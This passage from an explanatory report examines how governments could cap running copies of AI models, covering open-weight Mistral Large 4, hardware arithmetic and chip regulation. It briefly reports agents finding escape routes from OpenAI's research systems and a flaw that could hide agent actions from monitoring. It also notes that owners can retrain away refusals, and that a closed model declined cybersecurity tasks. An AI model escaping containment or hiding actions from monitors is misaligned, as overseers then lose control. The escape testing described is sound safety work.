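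OpenAI used the 11 days to strengthen its security, partly by having teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found several unknown ways out, which OpenAI closed before it resumed training. OpenAI therefore had to run some copies to find out whether it could safely run the rest. A legal shutdown would need a similar exception, and inspectors would have to make sure companies used it only for testing.

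OpenAI chose when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but as of 22 October, three weeks after training restarted, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

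## Open-weight models on privately owned hardware

OpenAI could pause its own agents because it controlled the weights and the chips. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, since anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without contacting the developer again. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral published the weights of its largest model on 29 October. To cap the number of running copies of Large 4, a government would have to reach everyone who owns suitable hardware.

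### Control after publication

People who run a model on their own machines send no requests to a provider, so no outside company has a record of when their sessions started, how many tokens they used or which account they belonged to, and none can block the next request. Mistral presents this as an advantage that gives organisations "the power to own, customize, and control their AI".

Governments can stop a model that only one company runs. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because officials feared that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. But an order to delete Mistral Large 4 would work only if everyone who had downloaded it complied. The main version is 1.06 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive and downloads in about two and a half hours at a gigabit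 a second. Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* offers a converted version, with short commands for running it on Windows, Mac or Linux. Hugging Face hosts both versions and could remove them, but copies people had already downloaded would still work.

Mistral keeps a little influence through its licence. Lautier explains in *Mistral Large 4* that anyone may use and modify the weights, but a company that sells access to the model as a service needs Mistral's agreement. Mistral also trained the model to refuse harmful requests and reports that it refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, but an owner can weaken those refusals with further training. Neither the licence nor the refusals limit how many copies a private owner runs.

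Many copies of open models may stay with hosting companies anyway, because this is often cheaper than running them privately. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) calculates that a rented server with eight current chips would have to write about 17,000 tokens a second, day and night, to match Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens. That is the output of 340 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. It concludes that running the model privately makes sense for organisations whose data cannot leave their own systems, but seldom saves money. A government could therefore cap many copies of open models by limiting the companies that host them. A tight cap, though, would lead those companies to raise their prices or turn customers away, which would give more customers a reason to buy their own chips.

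### How many copies 16 H100s can run

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, divided into groups called experts. It uses only a few experts for each token, or about 49 billion weights at a time. The chips must still hold all the weights, because the next token may need any expert. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, the model fits in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave outside monitored facilities.

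Each token takes two operations per active weight, or 98 billion. Sixteen H100s have a peak speed of 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. If a share u of that does useful work and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, then

copies = (1.6 × 10^16 × u) / (98 × 10^9 × 50) ≈ 3,300 × u.

At the 5 to 30% utilisation assumed earlier for OpenAI, this gives about 160 to 980 copies.

Limited memory lowers the upper figure. The weights leave at most 220 gigabytes for the sessions' caches, enough for 1.1 million tokens at the 200,000 bytes per token used in the earlier examples. If 980 copies shared that space, each would have about 1,100 tokens, which is enough for a short chat but too few for an agent working on a large program.

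Reading the weights also takes time. A large batch of sessions uses nearly every expert in each round, so the chips have to read almost the whole model. Together they can read about 54 terabytes a second, so a round with the memory full takes at least 23 milliseconds, and the chips can run at most about 42 rounds a second. To give each copy 50 tokens a second, the operator would need some rounds to produce more than one token per copy. Speculative decoding does this by guessing the next few tokens with little compute and having the full model check them all at once.

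vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) provides a measurement to compare with this arithmetic. Engineers at the company DaoCloud ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion weights and 40 billion active, on 24 Nvidia B300 chips. They required an average of at least 50 tokens a second for each session and a wait of no more than 2.5 seconds before the reply began. The chips managed about 700 sessions at once with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 300 with 16,000 and only 25 with 256,000.

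The 24 B300s have about five times as much memory as 16 H100s, so dividing by five gives a rough figure for the smaller cluster.

| Tokens per session | Sessions of Mistral Large 4 that fit in memory | DaoCloud's result divided by five |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | about 140 | about 140 |
| 16,000 | about 70 | about 60 |
| 256,000 | about 4 | about 5 |

The close match is partly luck, because B300s are faster and have more memory, GLM-5.2 is a smaller model, and the engineers stored its weights at about 4 bits each. They also gave every session a new prompt, whereas an agent that keeps returning to the same documents could reuse its cache. Still, both methods suggest that an owner of 16 H100s could run between a handful and about 150 copies, depending mostly on how much text each copy holds in its context.

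A lower limit on hardware would not necessarily keep the model off private machines. MIRI's limit might have to fall to eight H100s, which together have 640 gigabytes of memory. According to Digital Matters, Mistral also publishes a version that stores most weights at 4 bits and takes up 610 gigabytes, with no loss of accuracy on the tests it lists. Eight H100s could just hold that version, with room left for seven sessions of 20,000 tokens.

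### Smaller models and older chips

Storing each weight in fewer bits is the quickest way to fit a large model on a smaller machine. The smallest of Unsloth's versions of Mistral Large 4 takes up 233 gigabytes, at roughly one bit per weight. Lautier notes that no Mac can hold the 4-bit version, but a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory can hold the 1-bit and 2-bit ones. Nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses at those sizes, and a model that fits in memory may still run too slowly to be useful.

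A better small model makes more difference than compressing a large one. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares models on an index of general ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 with 320 billion weights, less than a third as many as Mistral's model, of which 18 billion are active. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 44 with 2.8 trillion weights.

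At 8 bits, GLM-5.3-Flash would leave 960 gigabytes free on the 16 H100s. If its caches took up as much space per token as Mistral Large 4's, the memory would have room for 600 sessions of 8,000 tokens instead of 140. The chips could do the arithmetic for at least 440 of them. A rule written for Mistral Large 4 would allow several times as many copies of a model that does better on the index. Developers can use distillation to pass a large model's abilities to a small one, so this gap between size and ability will probably keep widening.

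Old chips can run recent models too. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* describes a machine that Nick Mermiges built from cards dating from 2018. The machine runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 39 on the same index, and generates up to 184 tokens a second when writing code. The V100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so Mermiges's software unpacks the weights into a format the card can use. With 256,000 tokens of context, the first token takes 58 seconds to appear.

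Mermiges has only one machine, and few people would take the trouble to build one. But his 12 cards together have only about one and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so a limit of 16 H100s, or even two, would not apply to him. The cards' power caps total 2.1 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle uses, so an inspector could not find the server from its electricity use. In one test at a higher power setting, the machine shut down while handling four long chats at once. If every such server could handle four sessions at once at its normal power setting, the $500,000 that 16 H100s cost in 2025 would buy about 50 servers, enough to run about 200 copies. Second-hand cards would presumably become scarce and expensive if many people tried this.

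An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold at most about 30 billion weights at 4 bits each, a tenth as many as GLM-5.3-Flash has.

### How widely the hardware is spread

According to Epoch AI, the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Few of the other chips were probably in private homes and offices. Google and Meta together owned around a third of the world's total, and Epoch AI's rough guess is that each company's main AI division used about half of its share. Much of the rest of their hardware ran social media recommendations or served Google's cloud customers. Smaller AI companies and firms that host open-weight models probably used a good part of what remained outside Google and Meta, and governments know where to find most of these companies.

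The leading developers' share of the world's AI computing power may also grow. In a simplified example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of it and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world total triples. The two companies would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Even so, computing power outside the two companies would grow about sixtyfold in those five years.

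Falling hardware prices have a similar effect. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says that the chips needed for a given amount of computing power get about 30% cheaper each year. At that rate, hardware equal to 16 H100s would cost about $120,000 after four years. A limit fixed at 16 H100s would therefore affect more private individuals each year, and raising it to exempt them would allow more copies to run.

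### How far open models lag behind

Open-weight models are still worse than the best closed ones. Mistral reports that in a blind test, graders preferred code written by Claude Opus 5.5 to code written by Mistral Large 4 in 78% of cases. They preferred Mistral Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's in 64%. Mistral has no obvious reason to overstate its own model's loss to Claude.

Alexander estimated in 2026 that open models would match Fable and Mythos, another powerful Anthropic model, in six to twelve months if trends held. The full lag would be somewhat longer, because both models already existed when he wrote. The lag also varies by task. In cybersecurity tests reported by Tom's Hardware, Xiaomi's open MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56 and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 33, because Astra declined some of the tasks. Astra did clearly better on another test, finding 37% of the answers to MiMo's 26%.

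A home machine lags further behind, though it is hard to say by how much. Mermiges's server runs a model that scores within seven points of the best open model on the index, which suggests the extra delay can be short for a very patient owner who can spend $9,450. The delay for a laptop must be considerably longer. It also depends on the owner's standards, since a heavily compressed model may run on a Mac months before anyone knows how well it works.

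### If good answers take a lot of computation

Ord argues that published weights become less important if models depend heavily on inference. He imagines that developers stop scaling up training at about GPT-5's level and improve performance by using 100 times as much inference on each task. A free download would save users little, because they would still have to pay for the computation. Stolen weights would be less valuable for the same reason. In this scenario, 140 copies running on 16 H100s would complete only as many tasks as one or two copies do now.

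Limiting inference compute would help a government that wanted to protect jobs or prevent private users from running large groups of agents. Someone with half a million dollars of hardware could not compete with a company that had a hundred thousand chips, even if both had the same weights. Ord points out that users with more money would get better performance, and that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference.

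But Ord acknowledges that his argument fails for misuse that requires only a few good answers, such as help with a chemical weapon. If more thinking improves those answers, weaker open-weight models could become more dangerous even as they became less useful to businesses. A private owner could devote all 16 chips to one problem for a month, and a cap on the number of copies would not prevent this.

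Recent open models have not clearly moved in the direction Ord describes. According to Mistral, its released model nearly tied with GLM-5.3 on a set of coding tasks while using 47% fewer tokens. Between the model's preview and its release three weeks later, its score on another test rose by 13 percentage points and its output tokens fell by 30%. These are only two comparisons, and Mistral had a strong incentive to choose flattering ones. But they show that a developer can spend more on training to reduce the inference users need, which is the reverse of Ord's scenario.

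### AI chips and ordinary computers

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten for regulating AI chips. He puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so a cheaper device almost certainly does not contain one. Governments could therefore register AI chips and inspect the factories that make them and the data centres that hold them, without requiring licences for phones or laptops. Owners would need permission to resell the chips.

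He considers whether someone could get around this by linking ordinary devices. Delays and limited memory make many small chips far less useful than one large chip. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware was about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier run, and even that used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could gather in secret. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to roughly double, governments could make manufacturers trade permits or redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, production would not double until the mid-2030s.

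This argument is convincing for training but much less so for running copies, because someone who wants a thousand separate copies does not need to link a thousand machines. Each machine only has to hold the model, and a growing number of ordinary machines will be able to do that as developers fit more ability into fewer weights. Chips redesigned to prevent training might also still run inference well.

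The price test would also miss old data-centre cards, which can be very cheap. Mermiges bought 12 for less than a quarter of the price Alexander gives for one H100. A register that started with new chips would miss old ones that had already changed hands several times. These omissions probably don't matter for training frontier models, because old cards are slow and use a lot of power for what they do, but they matter quite a lot for capping copies of a model like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

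### Surveillance

Critics of Plan A called its chip rules a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that the rules would apply to factories, cloud companies and data centres. He expects them to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent and to move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile for annoying regulation. A chip expert he consulted thought the industry would start much lower, around the 20th percentile, but end in the same place.

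Alexander adds that people already accept more intrusive monitoring. Banks record whom their customers pay. OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence but decided not to, and the user later killed eight people in Canada. Alexander thinks it odd to accept such monitoring but object when the government wants to know which data centres have AI chips.

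His reply works for large data centres but not for a cap on copies that people run at home, because private hardware lets them avoid a company's monitoring. An official who wanted to know whether a registered owner was running 10 copies or 100 would need software on the machine or regular visits. To cover machines like Mermiges's, the official would first have to learn that they existed. Bostrom and Shulman's view that society must be able to govern digital minds even on private computers would require monitoring of this kind. Plan A avoids the problem because it includes no effort to hunt down existing open-weight models.

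### Concentration of power and open research

A limit on private copies would leave most of the remaining copies with governments and a few companies. People who fear a dictatorship more than an AI disaster have good reason to dislike this. If a government controlled every company that served models, published weights would give its opponents a way to use AI without permission.

Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. In exchange, AI companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that any other company with enough computing power could build comparable ones. Smaller countries would receive a share of computing power for joining. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander defends the plan by arguing that the present race also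 concentrates power, since one company might win it and then merge with its government or fight it.

His view is less optimistic than the paper's. A government could pass the ban on open weights and drop the requirement to publish research. It could also force foreign companies to block its citizens from using their models, and in his experience companies always comply with such demands from the United States. Ten companies in several countries would be much better than one, but someone refused by all ten would still have no alternative.

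The ban might do little harm if companies stop publishing their best models anyway. Alexander says that the latest open models cost more than $100 million to train, and doubts that anyone would publish a model that cost $10 billion. His doubt is plausible, but Mistral's business partly depends on customers who want to run a model on their own premises, and such customers might pay enough to keep some developers publishing.

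Researchers would lose more than free access. Companies that defend computer networks need a model that will examine dangerous code, and Astra's refusals show why a closed model can be a poor choice for them. Outside engineers also improve the software that runs open models. DaoCloud's team cut the average time per token from nearly 40 milliseconds to 17 on the same hardware, partly by working with other developers to find and fix faults, and then published its whole configuration. A company that could only send requests to someone else's model could not have done this work. Such research also lets each chip run more copies, so a government that caps hardware might come to see open research as a way around the cap.

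### New models and released ones

Capping copies of the newest closed models is much easier than capping copies of models whose weights have already been released. A few companies hold the weights of the newest closed models and run them in large data centres, where they can count sessions and refuse requests. A government can also set conditions before it lets them offer a model to the public, as the Fable case suggests. The cap would work until someone stole the weights or another developer published a model of similar ability.

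If Alexander's estimate is right, open models would reach a capped level of ability in perhaps a year. That would be long enough for the staged cap described earlier, which starts low when a model is new and rises over some months. A permanent cap would also require governments to stop the publication of comparable models. European governments would have to join any agreement between the United States and China, because Mistral, according to Lautier, trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres.

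For models already released, a cap on copies would amount to a limit on hardware. If governments found 98.5% of AI chips, as Plan A hopes, the missing chips would be equivalent to about 240,000 H100s, enough for 15,000 clusters of 16. Each cluster could run 140 copies of Mistral Large 4 in short sessions, for a total of about 2 million. In sessions of 256,000 tokens, the total would be around 60,000.

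Whether that matters depends on what the released models can do. They can keep competing with people for any job they already do well, and rules about newer models won't prevent this. They might also be able to work together in large groups. To run as many agents as joined the message board at OpenAI in July 2026, a private owner would need 9 to 17 clusters of 16 H100s, depending on how long the agents' sessions are. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $4 million to $9 million. Because the agents would exchange little besides text, the owner could keep the clusters in separate buildings and connect them over the ordinary internet.
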